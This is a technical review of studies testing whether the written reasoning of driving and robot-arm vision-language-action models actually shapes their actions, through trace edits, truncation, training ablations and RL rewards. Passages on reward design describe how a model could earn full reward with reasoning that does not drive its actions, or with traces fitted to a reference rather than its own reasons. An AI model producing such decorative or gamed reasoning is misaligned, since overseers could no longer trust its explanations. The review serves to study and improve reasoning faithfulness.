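The benchmark's best-known finding is that question-answering accuracy and trajectory accuracy are uncorrelated across the 13 models, with a coefficient of about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. UniDrive-VLA ranked first on trajectory accuracy but seventh on the questions, while Cosmos-Reason2 ranked first on the questions and fifth on trajectory accuracy.

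That coefficient uses path errors on the original scenes, without any described change. The same calculation on the published averages for described changes gives about 0.30 for the forward-looking cases and 0.67 for the past-looking ones, so models that answered more questions correctly tended to have larger path errors. This probably reflects the scoring more than the reasoning, since short default paths can be close to many references, and the past-looking prompt may mislead models that follow it carefully.

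Thirteen models are also too few to rule out a relationship. With a measured correlation of −0.1, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48.

A correlation across models also doesn't show whether any one model acts on its own answers. A model could follow or ignore its answers when driving, however good those answers are. For Alpamayo-1.5, *CausalDriveBench* claims that paths shift in the right direction even when the written answer disagrees. It cites good path changes in 16.8 percent of cases and mismatched answers in 57.4 percent, but these could be entirely separate cases. A direct test would compare the answer and the path in each case to check whether the path slows more often when the model has just answered that it would brake.

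## Altering and cutting short the written plans of robot arms

Success is easier to define for a robot arm than for a car, because a simulator can check whether, for example, a bottle is on a rack. A driving trace usually gives a reason for a maneuver, such as a pedestrian on the crosswalk, while a manipulation trace breaks down the verbal instruction the model was given, such as putting a banana on a plate, into what the arm should do next.

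*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the embodied chain-of-thought format from Zawalski and colleagues, with a restatement of the task at the start and a list of visible objects at the end. For the banana, the plan might be to grasp it, lift it and lower it onto the plate. The sub-task would be "grasp the banana" and the movement "move down."

In 1,110 recorded episodes, only 8.4 percent of the written plan changed per time step on average, but the original model rewrites all of it and takes about 5 seconds per step. Duan and colleagues cut this to 2.2 seconds by reusing text from the previous step and generating the parts of the plan in parallel. An asynchronous version, in which the arm moves without waiting for the plan to update, took 0.7 seconds.

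### Forcing an action before the trace is finished

To check whether the text still guided the arm, Duan and colleagues interrupted it. For a trace with N parts, they made the model act after the first i parts, then compared that action, Aᵢ, with the action A that follows the full trace:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

AF stands for "action faithfulness." The right side is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching numbers in the two actions. In an invented example, each action is a movement in centimeters:

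| Text before the forced action | Forward, left, up | AF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, −2 | 1 |
| Task and plan | 0, 2, 0 | 7 |
| Task, plan and sub-task | 3, 1, −1 | 2 |
| Full trace | 3, 0, −2 | 0 |

When the text is cut after the task and plan, the distance is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Duan and colleagues interpret a large distance as a sign of faithfulness, because the text after the cut must have changed the action.

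A large distance shows that the action depends on the later text, but not necessarily on its meaning. Cutting the trace also shortens the input and forces the model to act at a point where it has always written more text. A model that reacted only to the length of its trace, as ORION partly does, could score high. Replacing the later text with filler of the same length, or with a plan for another task, would help separate these explanations.

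Duan and colleagues ran the test over 1,000 steps from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. For most parts of the trace, their parallel version scored about the same as the original. It scored slightly lower when they cut the trace just before the list of visible objects, possibly because that list changes often and the parallel version uses a copy one step old. The asynchronous version generally scored lower, probably because its text lags further behind the arm.

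The score was also notably low when the model wrote no reasoning at all, which is odd because that cut removes the most text. Duan and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA, the model theirs is based on. OpenVLA acts without written reasoning, and their model may have kept that ability.

This is plausible, but it weakens the case for treating the score as faithfulness. If the arm makes nearly the same movement with no text as with all of it, the trace as a whole has little effect on the movement. The larger distances when the text is cut partway may come from interrupting a format the model learned to complete. The text could still matter when it conflicts with the images, as it did for Alpamayo-1.5, even though that model's path barely changed when researchers deleted its reasoning.

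Less dependence on the text did not mean worse performance. The asynchronous version completed 77.5 percent of the LIBERO trials, compared with 70.3 percent for the original model and 80.0 percent for the parallel version.

### Changing the words of the plan

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) edited the text instead of cutting it short. They cite the early-action scores as causal evidence that the content of a robot's reasoning influences its actions, but their own experiment tests that claim much better.

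They used DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a reasoning trace and then produces ten movements at once, each with access to the whole trace. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) asks whether such reasoning is "mere decoration." The model's developers added reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards completed tasks, partly to tie the reasoning to the action.

At each step, Trinh and colleagues let the model write its trace, altered the text, and had the model compute its movements from the altered version, with the same camera images and instruction. They ran 2,400 episodes per type of edit across 40 LIBERO tasks in four groups. With its unaltered text, the model succeeded 95.4 percent of the time.

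The table gives the change in success in percentage points, for all tasks and for the group called Goal:

| Change to the trace | All tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different object names | −8.3 | −19.3 |
| Sentences in random order | Within 1 | Within 2 |
| Opposite direction words, such as "left" for "right" | Within 1 | Within 2.5 |
| Filler | Within 1 | Within 2 |
| Half of the tokens random | Within 1 | −4.4 |
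| All of the tokens random | −5.3 | −16.5 |
| Plausible but wrong plan from another language model | −0.5 | Within 4 |

Among the edits that left the text readable, only changing the object names had a large effect. When the task was to put a wine bottle on a rack, changing "wine bottle" to "caddy" and "rack" to "salad dressing" lowered success by 45 points. With the wrong names, the arm also took 36 percent more steps on Goal tasks. Reversing every direction word made almost no difference, so the arm seems to get directions from the cameras.

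Trinh and colleagues conclude that the action decoder needs correct object names in the trace, but the filler result is hard to reconcile with this. The first version of their paper describes filler that replaces the entire trace, including every object name, yet success hardly changed. If that description is correct, wrong names hurt performance but the arm can work without names, much as Alpamayo-1.5 can work without its reasoning. A later appendix instead describes the filler as text added to the trace, with the names left in place. If this second description is correct, the result doesn't show whether the arm can work without names.

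Replacing every token with a random one removes the names, and it lowered success on Goal tasks. This doesn't settle the question, because a long string drawn from the model's whole vocabulary might disrupt the decoder for reasons other than the missing names.

It is also unclear why the plausible wrong plans did so little harm. Trinh and colleagues had asked the language model to name the wrong target, and they attribute the small effect to its plans still mentioning objects in the scene. But a wrong object that is present should be especially misleading, because the arm can reach for it. They saw this pattern in five recorded attempts to turn on a stove. In the two attempts where the altered trace named cream cheese, which was on the table, the arm went for it and failed. When the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which were there, the arm turned on the stove anyway. Five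 attempts are too few to establish the pattern. Counting how often the language model's plans actually named a wrong target would help explain their small effect.

The comparison with OpenVLA-OFT adds little. That model writes no reasoning, so the reported finding that edits to the trace cannot harm it is true by definition.

### When the instruction and the plan disagree

In most of these tests, the instruction still named the correct object, so the arm could recover the goal from it. Trinh and colleagues later put the correct information in only the instruction or only the plan. They used the ten Goal tasks, which share one scene and one set of objects, so the images can't show whether the arm should open the drawer or turn on the stove. The arm has to get the goal from words.

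| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, a correct trace raised success from 11.5 to 59.3 percent, which is strong evidence that the meaning of the trace can direct the arm. Success rose from 3.3 to 90 percent on the stove task but only from 0 to 10 percent on the wine rack task.

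Before running the test with a correct trace and a wrong instruction, Trinh and colleagues registered a prediction that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, which would mean that the trace carried nearly all the information about the target. Success was 38 points below normal, so they report the prediction as false.

The table also allows a rough mediation analysis. Changing both texts lowers success from 97.3 to 11.5, a drop of 85.8 points. If the instruction changes first, success falls by 38.0 points, and the wrong trace then accounts for the remaining 47.8, or 56 percent of the total. If the trace changes first, it accounts for 20.8 points, or 24 percent. The trace's share is smaller in that order because the correct instruction partly makes up for the wrong trace. Both shares are approximate because the two rows used different wrong traces.

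Their choice of wrong names may have increased the effect of the trace. Most of the replacement objects were missing from the scene, so the instruction often called for something impossible. The arm might follow its trace less closely if the instruction named another object on the table. They also ran no full episodes with the model's own trace reinserted, so some of the loss could come from the insertion procedure. They checked the procedure at only one moment of one task, where reinserting the original text changed no component of the movement by more than 0.024, compared with 0.126 for text with wrong object names.

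### Choosing an action that fits the plan

A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of an arm that plans to pick up the soup but grasps the cream cheese. They call this a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness," but they define that faithfulness as the arm achieving what the plan describes, which is reasoning-action agreement in this report's terms.

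They trained π0, an existing VLA, to write a full plan, the steps already completed and the next step. On familiar tasks, a version trained on their smallest dataset wrote correct plans every time, and most failures came from the movements. So they left the model alone and added a selection procedure called SEAL:

1. The model samples ten sequences of movements for the next step of the plan.
2. A simulator runs each sequence in its own copy of the scene.
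3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares images of the result with the plan and marks it as a success or a failure.
4. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes.

Sampling helps if the model sometimes gets the movement right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This is about 97 percent for p = 0.3 and 40 percent for p = 0.05. If the model can't perform the movement at all, selection can't help.

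The selection step makes the plan affect the arm's behavior even if the model ignores the plan. Suppose the model reaches for the soup in half of its attempts and the butter in the other half, whatever it has written. If the plan names the soup, GPT-4o rejects the butter attempts and the arm picks up the soup. If an experimenter changed the plan to name the butter, the arm would pick up the butter. The plan's meaning would determine the outcome, but only through the selection step, because the model would produce the same mix of attempts in both cases.

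The table gives success rates in percent for models trained on the largest dataset:

| Test | π0, no written plan | With written plans | With plans and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Rephrased instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| New descriptions of objects | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Added or replaced objects | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| New camera angle and background | 28 | 25 | 45 |
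| New combinations of known skills | 16 | 38 | 53 |

The gain on familiar tasks may be overstated. The paper's results for individual tasks average 91 percent without selection, so the improvement would be about 6 points instead of 8. Selection also gave no benefit on new combinations when the model had trained on the smallest dataset. Success there was 18 percent without selection and 16 percent with it, though that test had only two tasks.

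Wu and colleagues also tried selecting movements with a learned estimate of future success, which doesn't use the written plan. On new combinations, this did no better than π0 alone, at 16 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the plan's contribution, because the estimate came from a different model that was weaker at language and judged short stretches of movement. Having GPT-4o judge the same simulated results against the original instruction would show how much the plan adds.

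The method probably works better in the simulator than it would on a physical robot. In these tests, each outcome was predicted in an exact copy of the scene where the arm then acted, so a movement that worked in the copy would work again. A physical robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either could mispredict whether an object will slip.

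Selection also takes time, raising the average computing time per step from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten. GPT-4o takes 7 to 10 seconds to give each answer, but this delay is spread across steps in the average. The arm can't start a selected sequence until an answer arrives, so it may pause for several seconds before each part of the plan. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object.

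Selecting actions to match the text makes sense only if the text is better than the actions the model would otherwise take. The text was better in these robot tests, but Wagner and colleagues found the opposite for newer driving models, so selecting actions this way would probably make those models drive slightly worse.

### Comparing robot arms with cars

*When Reasoning Helps Action* corrected the reasoning of a driving model and a manipulation model without changing the models themselves. While a reasoning trace is still incomplete, a separate model predicts whether it will be correct. If an error seems likely, the method favors words that should lead to a better trace.

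For Alpamayo-1.5, the share of correct traces rose from 75.9 to 90.0 percent, and the collision rate fell by 30.4 percent on a set of difficult simulated scenes. For DeepThinkVLA, correct statements about whether the gripper was holding an object rose from 69.3 to 90.2 percent, and correct choices of action rose from 68.8 to 85.9 percent, but task success over 1,509 episodes changed little.

The driving improvement may be partly due to how the researchers chose the scenes. The difficult set contains the 300 of 888 scenes in which the uncorrected model strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded path. Some of those failures could have been bad luck, so a second uncorrected run might also have gone better. Bad luck can't explain the whole improvement, because the method also outperformed choosing the best of four uncorrected traces on the same scenes.

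The robot result may differ from the large effects that Trinh and colleagues found in the same model because the two groups changed different kinds of content. In one printed example, the original trace wrongly stated that the gripper was holding the cream cheese. Correcting the trace to state that the arm was still approaching it barely changed the movements. Both versions named the correct object. DeepThinkVLA may use its text to identify the target and its cameras to determine whether the gripper is holding it.

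This doesn't establish that text matters more in driving models than in robot-arm models. All the edits to robot text came from one model, and driving models differ greatly. For example, Alpamayo-1.5 braked for invented obstacles, while ORION responded to a repeated word.

Driving studies usually report how far a path moves, but these robot studies mostly report whether the arm finished its task. An arm that reaches for the wrong object can often go back and try again, as the extra steps on Goal tasks suggest, whereas a car that starts braking too late may not be able to recover. A robot's success rate can therefore hide large changes in its movement.

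The arm also has a written instruction that names its target. If editing the trace doesn't change the arm's behavior, the model may be getting the right answer from that instruction. A driving model may receive an instruction to turn left, but it normally has none telling it to stop for a particular pedestrian, so the images are its main alternative to the trace. Because the driving experiments lack such an instruction, it is hard to compare how much the two kinds of model rely on their own reasoning.

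## Training models with and without reasoning

Researchers can test the effect of reasoning by changing a model's training data, as well as by editing the traces of a finished model. They train one version on actions with written reasoning and another on the actions alone, then compare their performance. This is called an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. NVIDIA's evidence that reasoning improves Alpamayo's driving comes from this kind of comparison, as does the 28-point gain that Zawalski and colleagues reported for robot arms.

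If the version trained on reasoning does better, the reasoning data was useful. But the two versions are different networks, so the comparison doesn't reveal whether the better one uses its text when it acts. A third condition helps with this, in which the model trained on reasoning acts without writing any. The total gain then splits into two parts:

total gain = (trained with reasoning, text on − trained with reasoning, text off) + (trained with reasoning, text off − trained without reasoning)

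The first part is what the text contributes at run time. The second is what the reasoning data left behind in the network.

### Driving without reasoning or cameras

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, measured the total gain from reasoning in driving. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. GPT-4.1 received the images, the true state of the scene and the path the driver went on to take, and wrote reasoning to explain that path. People reviewed about a tenth of the results.

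DriveMind keeps the camera images separate from what the researchers call "textual priors," which are lines of text giving the car's current state, its past positions and its navigation goal. They could therefore leave out one kind of input at a time. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and tested each on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. These are the results at three seconds:

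| What the version had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and all priors | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| Images and all priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| All priors | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Reasoning and images, no past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
| Reasoning and images, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

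Training on reasoning made no measurable difference to the scores. The collision rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with it, or about 11 of 2,800 scenarios, which is about the difference expected from chance. The model also drove just as well without cameras. Results were similar with LLaVA, another vision-language model.

Based on these results, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis: models trained with current methods plan mostly from the textual priors, and their reasoning is an "ancillary byproduct" of training rather than a causal mediator.

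However, the camera result weakens the case against reasoning. If a model can score 92 by projecting the car's recent motion three seconds ahead, reasoning about traffic can hardly raise the score on this test. A model that based every decision on a careful written analysis would score about the same as one that ignored its analysis.

The drop without priors is also hard to interpret because the images appear to show a single moment, which isn't enough to determine the car's speed. Cars traveling at 10 and 12 m/s end up 6 meters apart after three seconds, and a model can't work out which speed is right by reasoning about one photograph. A better test would remove the priors and compare models trained with and without reasoning, but the study has no version that lacks both priors and reasoning.

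Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding accurate paths and the right output format. RL slightly lowered the closed-loop score of the model already trained on reasoning, to 91.74. They also applied RL directly to the base model, and write that without priors the result was well below the base model. The RL-trained model did have a worse open-loop score (27.84 against 31.50) and worse collision results, but its closed-loop score was higher (55.44 against 36.99).

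### The objection from KAIST, and a probe of the priors

Manalu and colleagues object that these ablations never hold a model fixed and edit its reasoning about a scene. One model might plan directly from the car's recent speed, while another reads the same speed, writes "continue at 10 m/s" and plans from that sentence. Both would score about 92, but only the second would brake if an experimenter changed the sentence to "stop." A training ablation can't distinguish the two models, so it can't establish that the reasoning is a byproduct.

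In another analysis, this time of finished models, Song and colleagues measured attention, the weights a network gives to earlier tokens as it produces new ones. While the model generated its path, the priors received 27 percent of the attention in the final layer, the reasoning 19 percent and the images less than 2 percent. The researchers conclude that the model relies "almost exclusively" on the priors, but the reasoning received more attention than the priors in the shallow and middle layers. Attention is also only a rough guide to what determines an output.

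They then changed the priors slightly and ran the models again, a method they call a causal probe. They expected a plan grounded in images and reasoning to stay about the same. In the first test, they gave the car a false sideways velocity equal to 10 percent of its speed. This moved the end of the path sideways by 8.71 meters in the reasoning model after RL and by 7.58 meters in their version of OmniDrive.

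Carrying the false velocity forward for three seconds would produce the larger shift only if the car were traveling at about 29 m/s (105 km/h). The models' plans therefore shifted too much, unless they extended beyond three seconds. But the change in velocity is more severe than it sounds, since a car moving at 6 degrees to its heading is skidding. A sensible planner also needs to know the car's velocity, so a response to it doesn't imply that the planner ignores its text.

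The second test is more convincing. The researchers mirrored the car's past positions, so that a car that had merged from the left appeared to have come from the right, but they didn't change its current state. Both models consistently reversed their planned direction. The reasoning model often still wrote an argument for turning left, then planned a right turn. The history must have affected the plan without passing through the text, and it overrode the written argument. This is good evidence that the history has a strong direct effect on that model's plans, although the test doesn't measure how much the text contributes when it agrees with the history.

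### Three reasons why reasoning might help a robot

The robot studies found larger gains from reasoning. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) proposed three explanations for these gains and trained model variants to isolate each.

The first explanation is that learning to write about objects and movements improves the network's representations, the internal features from which it computes its actions. If so, a model should keep most of the benefit when it writes nothing at run time. The second is that reasoning acts as a curriculum, in which the model first learns to turn "move left" into a motor command, then learns the harder task of producing the same command from an image. The third is that additional tokens give the network more computation before it acts, whatever the tokens mean.

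The researchers tested these ideas on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, in its standard form and in two harder forms with shifted objects and added clutter. Each variant ran 13,500 episodes:

| Variant | What happens in training | Text at run time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | The model learns actions only | None | 67.4% |
| Full reasoning | It learns to write reasoning, then act | Reasoning | 76.6% |
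| Pre-training (representations) | It learns to write reasoning first, and only afterward to act | None | 72.8% |
| Co-training (representations) | Half of the examples teach reasoning and half teach actions | None | 69.3% |
| Reasoning dropout (representations) | It learns to write reasoning, then act, but random parts of the reasoning are missing | None | 76.4% |
| Scaffolding (curriculum) | It reads supplied reasoning, sometimes with parts missing, but doesn't learn to write it | None | 70.3% |
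| Thinking tokens (computation) | It reads 50 to 350 meaningless tokens before acting | 100 to 300 meaningless tokens | 63.4–63.9% |

Reasoning dropout removes a random number of reasoning steps from each training example, sometimes all of them. The model therefore learns to act with full, partial or no reasoning, and can skip the reasoning at run time. On LIBERO-90, it did almost exactly as well as the model that wrote out all its reasoning.

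This favors the first explanation. Scaffolding scored 6.1 points lower than dropout, and the only difference between them is that with scaffolding the model never learns to write the reasoning. Pre-training also helped, though some of its gain may come from that variant's 100,000 extra training steps.

The meaningless tokens lowered success, so a longer sequence alone isn't enough to raise it. Computation at run time could still help in other ways. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can store an intermediate result in a written plan and read it back, which it can't do with a fixed row of periods.

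### Switching off the text in one model

Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a physical robot arm, with 111 trials per condition. The two sets of results divide the gain very differently:

| Success rate | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning, text off | Trained with reasoning, text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 67.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| Physical robot | 50.5% | 60.4% | 77.5% |

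Training with reasoning adds 9.2 points on LIBERO-90, and 9.0 of them remain when the model writes no reasoning. On the physical robot, the total gain is 27.0 points, close to what Zawalski and colleagues originally reported, but 17.1 of those points are lost when the model writes no reasoning (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 29 points).

The physical result matters more for faithfulness because both conditions used the same network, the model that Zawalski and colleagues released. Many of its training examples happened to lack reasoning, so it had learned to act without any. This partly answers the objection that deletion tests on driving models may remove a trace the model is not used to missing. The model may still have had less practice acting without reasoning than with it, which would exaggerate the drop in performance when reasoning is removed.

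The text helped most with unfamiliar objects and awkward movements. When the target was on a raised surface, the arm succeeded in 7 of 12 trials with text and 3 of 12 without. When it had to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, it succeeded in 6 of 9 trials with text and 2 of 9 without. It did slightly better without text when placing one object to the left or right of another. The samples are small, but the results resemble what Trinh and colleagues found when they edited another robot's traces, where changing direction words had little effect compared with changing object names.

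Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is too narrow for a model to need to write out its reasoning. The plans and object lists vary little from one attempt at a task to the next, so the network can memorize what it would have written.

Even on the physical robot, a model that learned to write reasoning first and actions afterward reached 69.4 percent without writing any text at run time, achieving 70 percent of the gain from full reasoning. However, it had 20,000 additional training steps, and it failed all nine attempts at the ketchup, wrench and mallet. Still, the released model seems to depend on text for some abilities that a differently trained model can acquire without it.

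### Which kinds of reasoning help

A robot's reasoning can include anything from a general plan to the coordinates of a mug. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a study led by Xiaomi Robotics, compares these kinds of reasoning. The researchers added structured reasoning to 978,743 recorded robot trajectories, about 2,600 hours, from five public datasets, but they tested individual kinds of text on a smaller scale. For these tests, they trained a model on 5,000 trajectories from VLABench, a difficult simulated benchmark, in some cases after pre-training on the roughly 44,000 trajectories from the Bridge dataset.

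The table gives average success on VLABench, in percent:

| Reasoning in the training data | No pre-training | Bridge pre-training | Bridge pre-training with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Reason for the current sub-task | 18.0 | 24.3 | 24.6 |
| Movement in words | 23.1 | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| Future path of the gripper in the image | 23.8 | 26.6 | 28.2 |
| Current position of the gripper | 18.3 | 19.6 | 24.4 |
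| Boxes around objects | 17.6 | 19.1 | 24.2 |
| All kinds | 27.2 | 27.7 | 29.2 |

Reasons for the current sub-task, the text that most resembles an explanation, did not help by themselves, and neither did goals or plans. The kinds that helped were movement descriptions, such as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", and the coordinates of the gripper's path over the next few moments. The researchers derived both from the recorded motion that the model was learning to reproduce, so this "reasoning" is largely the action in another format. Adding reasons to movement descriptions raised success only from 23.1 to 24.2 percent.

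Object boxes and gripper positions lowered performance the most after Bridge pre-training, by about 6 points each. The researchers call this "CoT contamination." A detector may place the box around a motionless mug in slightly different positions in consecutive frames, so the model has to learn different answers for nearly identical images.

That account explains the results for the boxes better than those for the gripper. According to the study's appendix, the same geometric projection supplies the gripper's current position, which hurt performance, and its future path, which helped. If the projection was noisy, the noise should have degraded both. The future path may be informative enough to outweigh the noise, but the results don't establish this.

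Reasoning dropout removed most of the damage. This version left the entire reasoning blank in half of the training examples and trained the model to produce the same action. This may help because the model no longer needs a correct box to act. Dropout also halves the number of bad labels the model learns from, which could be the simpler explanation.

More reasoning data sometimes lowered performance. When the model wrote its actions as tokens after the reasoning, pre-training on four datasets instead of none lowered VLABench success by 2 to 4 points, even with dropout. The researchers' final model, ERVLA, improved steadily with more data. It uses a separate action decoder and skips the reasoning text at run time by default.

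ERVLA succeeded in 86.9 percent of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, compared with 70.8 percent for the same model trained without reasoning. On VLABench, the figures were 53.2 and 40.9 percent. Removing another training aid, in which the backbone generates and scores several candidate movements, lowered success even more, to 61.9 percent on LIBERO-Plus and 39.2 percent on VLABench. Reasoning seems to be one of several extra training tasks that can improve the features a robot uses to act.

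### Useful in training, decorative at run time

If reasoning helps mainly by shaping a network during training, it can be functional while the text that the finished model writes is decorative.

ERVLA and the dropout results on LIBERO-90 support the first half of this claim, since they show that models can keep the benefit of reasoning data without writing out any reasoning. They don't establish the second half, because a model that acts equally well with and without text may still follow the text when it is wrong. For example, altering the decisions in Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed its behavior, but removing the trace had almost no effect. A proper test would be to write a wrong plan into the trace of a dropout-trained model and check whether the arm follows it.

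Several results count against a purely training-based explanation. The released robot model lost 17 points when Chen and colleagues switched off its text. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, a correct trace partly made up for a wrong instruction. Training alone can't explain this, because the network was the same in both conditions. Even the ERVLA researchers assume that the actions depend on the text when they attribute the poor scaling of written reasoning to errors that spread from the reasoning to the actions.

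The evidence from driving models is weaker, both for and against the decoupling hypothesis. Song and colleagues found no benefit from reasoning data, so their models are not examples of training that helps while the generated text has no effect on driving. NVIDIA reported a benefit for Alpamayo on difficult scenes, where recent motion is presumably a poorer guide, but its comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on reasoning from the effect of generating it at run time. The null result for Alpamayo-1.5 in *CausalDriveBench* fits the hypothesis but conflicts with two other studies of the same model.

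Reasoning dropout also makes it easy to produce reasoning text that has no effect on a model's actions. Skipping the reasoning roughly triples the speed of the robot models that Chen and colleagues tested, so developers have a good reason to compute actions without it. The same model can still write a reasoning trace on request, for a log or a passenger. If the model computed the action without reasoning, that trace cannot have influenced the action, however well the two agree.

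## Rewarding reasoning in training, and what it leaves unfixed

Reasoning dropout teaches a model to act without its text. Developers who want the text to matter can instead reward good reasoning during reinforcement learning (RL). The driving studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the reward for each attempt, rᵢ, with the average for the whole group of attempts at the same scene, r̄:

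Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and the rest less likely. It can only favor qualities that the scoring rule measures, so it reinforces a high-scoring unfaithful trace as much as a faithful one with the same score.

### What the usual rewards can detect

The simplest reward depends only on the path. In *Alpamayo-R1* it has three terms:

r_traj = λ₁ · ‖x_pred − x_expert‖² + λ₂ · [collision] + λ₃ · jerk

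The first term is the squared distance between the model's path and the human driver's, the second is 1 if the path hits something, and the third, jerk, measures abrupt changes in acceleration. The weights λ have to be negative because all three terms measure things to avoid. The formula doesn't include the reasoning text, so a model that wrote "keep lane, the road is clear" in every scene would get full reward as long as it drove well.

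NVIDIA's researchers add a reward for reasoning. A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, compares the driving model's reasoning trace with the reference trace in the training data and grades it from 0 to 5. A 5 requires the same behavior and causes as the reference. The grader receives the camera images and both traces but not the planned path, so the driving model can write "yield to the pedestrian", plan a path that doesn't yield, and still get a 5.

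This reward can also discourage honest explanations. In the example of the car that slows near a cyclist because of a van's brake lights, the reference trace might cite the cyclist. The model would then get a 5 for citing the cyclist but about a 3 for correctly citing the van, since a 3 is the grade for roughly correct behavior with incomplete or slightly incorrect reasoning. Training would push the model to give the reference's reason instead of its own.

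A third reward measures whether the reasoning matches the action. A program converts the path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left," and extracts the intended behavior from the trace. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. Otherwise it is 0, including when the program can't identify a maneuver in the text. The program doesn't check the stated reason, so a trace that says "stop for the fallen tree" earns the full reward on an empty road if the car stops.

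Combining the rewards closes some of these loopholes. The judge would penalize the imaginary tree, and the agreement rule would penalize writing "yield" and then driving on. But a model could still plan entirely from the images, write an accurate commentary alongside, and get the maximum score on all three rewards, because none of them tests whether changing the text changes the path.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that RL raised reasoning quality by 45 percent and reasoning-action agreement by 37 percent. A large reasoning model graded the reasoning quality, and the same kind of model supplied the reward. If the agreement figure also comes from the reward's rules, it may not match the agreement people would see. Yu and colleagues found that rules modeled on NVIDIA's description caught only 9 of 26 real mismatches in Alpamayo-1.5.

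NVIDIA's choice of training scenes could make errors in the reward more harmful. To save computing time, the researchers favor scenes where the model's probabilities match the rewards least, then add a similar number of random scenes. A large mismatch can mean the model still has something to learn, but mismatches also occur where the model is right and the scoring rule is wrong. A penalty for moving too far from the supervised model limits the harm from these errors.

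### Better paths without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues examined whether reasoning improves along with driving. They ran versions of an Alpamayo model from before and after RL training on 200 scenes from NVIDIA's public set of unusual driving situations. An annotator compared each pair of reasoning traces and recorded whether the explanation had changed and whether it had become better, worse or neither. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's in the sideways and forward directions.

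Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new reasoning, but the RL model's path was often better even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse. In the forward direction, the RL model did about equally well with grounded and ungrounded reasoning when the two traces were similar in quality. The earlier model did better only where one ungrounded explanation replaced another.

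The study is small for this many comparisons. The annotator sorted the 200 scenes into six categories, an average of 33 each, and a win rate from 33 scenes has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The paper describes one annotator and gives no measure of agreement with a second. It also doesn't identify the earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint was the public Alpamayo-R1, the backbone and training data changed along with the use of RL.

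The text may still affect the driving even when training improves the path and leaves the trace unchanged. For example, the model might write "slow down for the pedestrian" both before and after training, and that sentence could make the car slow down in both cases, while training only improves the timing of the braking. But the study does show that better driving is poor evidence of better reasoning, which is reason enough not to rely on a trajectory reward to improve the text.

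### Training with a critic's grades

Foutter and colleagues then used Pinocchio, the critic they had trained to apply five consistency checks, as a source of rewards. They started from their supervised model, a version of Qwen3-VL-4B, and trained it on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. Each attempt received the sum of three terms:

r = −ADE + Σ log P(consistent) + r_format

The middle term is the sum of the log probabilities that the critic assigns to each check passing. The last term is +1 if the output has the required parts and −10 if it doesn't.

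The logarithm heavily penalizes a severe failure on a single check. If the critic gives all five checks a probability of 0.9, the middle term is about −0.5. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.01, the term drops to about −5.0. That drop lowers the reward as much as an extra 4.5 meters of average displacement error (ADE) would, because the formula weights the terms equally despite their different units.

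The researchers trained four other models from the same starting point:

- The ADE model was rewarded only for low trajectory error.
- The judge model got a grade from 0 to 5 from an ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B, using NVIDIA's rubric. Unlike NVIDIA's judge, this one received the reference path and the predicted path as well as the traces.
- ADE-Reason rewarded a trace for raising the model's confidence in its own path, compared with its confidence in that path without the trace.
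- ADE-Swap rewarded a model for being more confident in its path with its own reasoning than with reasoning for a different maneuver.

Gemini graded all the models on the German test set of about 20,000 scenes. The columns from "Scene" onward give the percentage of traces that passed each check:

| Training | ADE (m) | Passed all five | Scene to description | Description to justification | Justification to maneuver | Maneuver to trajectory | Justification to trajectory |
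|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.117 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| ADE | 4.169 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
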